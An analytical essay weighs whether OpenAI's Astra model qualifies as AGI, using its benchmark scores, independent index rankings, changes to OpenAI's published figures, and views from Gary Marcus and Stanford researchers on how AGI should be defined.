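OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The evidence that Astra meets this definition is much weaker. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. Business Standard gives no human scores, so these numbers can't show directly whether Astra outperforms people. But a worker who failed on more than half of the workflows would need regular supervision, which is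 hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous".

Independent results were mixed. Live Science reports that on GDPval-AA, which covers workplace tasks from 44 occupations, Astra ranked well below OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra scored no higher than Sol and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. After the firm revised the index on 7 September, Astra shared first place with Fable 5.1. A claim of AGI should not depend on which version of an index someone uses.

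Some of OpenAI's own figures changed around the launch. A draft for journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published rate at which Astra invents facts dropped from 4.2% to 2.0% before OpenAI restored the original figure. Stanford AI researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy blamed the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. The changes are too small to affect whether Astra is AGI, but they are a reason to rely on outside evaluators.

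Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, told Expansión that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate. According to the newspaper, he also thinks Astra falls short of the conventional definitions despite its progress in areas such as programming. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which offers a definition based on ten abilities. Those abilities would be a sensible way to examine Astra, particularly its capacity to store new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

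Another response is that the question has no sharp answer. A participant in the discussion of *AGI is Here* suggests the term "minimum viable AGI" for systems that someone could reasonably call AGI but many would not. Astra fits this description well. The term explains why well-informed people can agree on all the scores and still disagree about the label, but it doesn't help decide what Astra can be trusted to do.

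Brockman's claim was premature by the standard of the proposed test. Nobody has reported that Astra built a leading model by itself, and in InnovationEval it did worse than a published training method that it had probably encountered. Brockman could accept this and still maintain his claim, because a system could do most of the world's valuable work without being able to build a foundation model.
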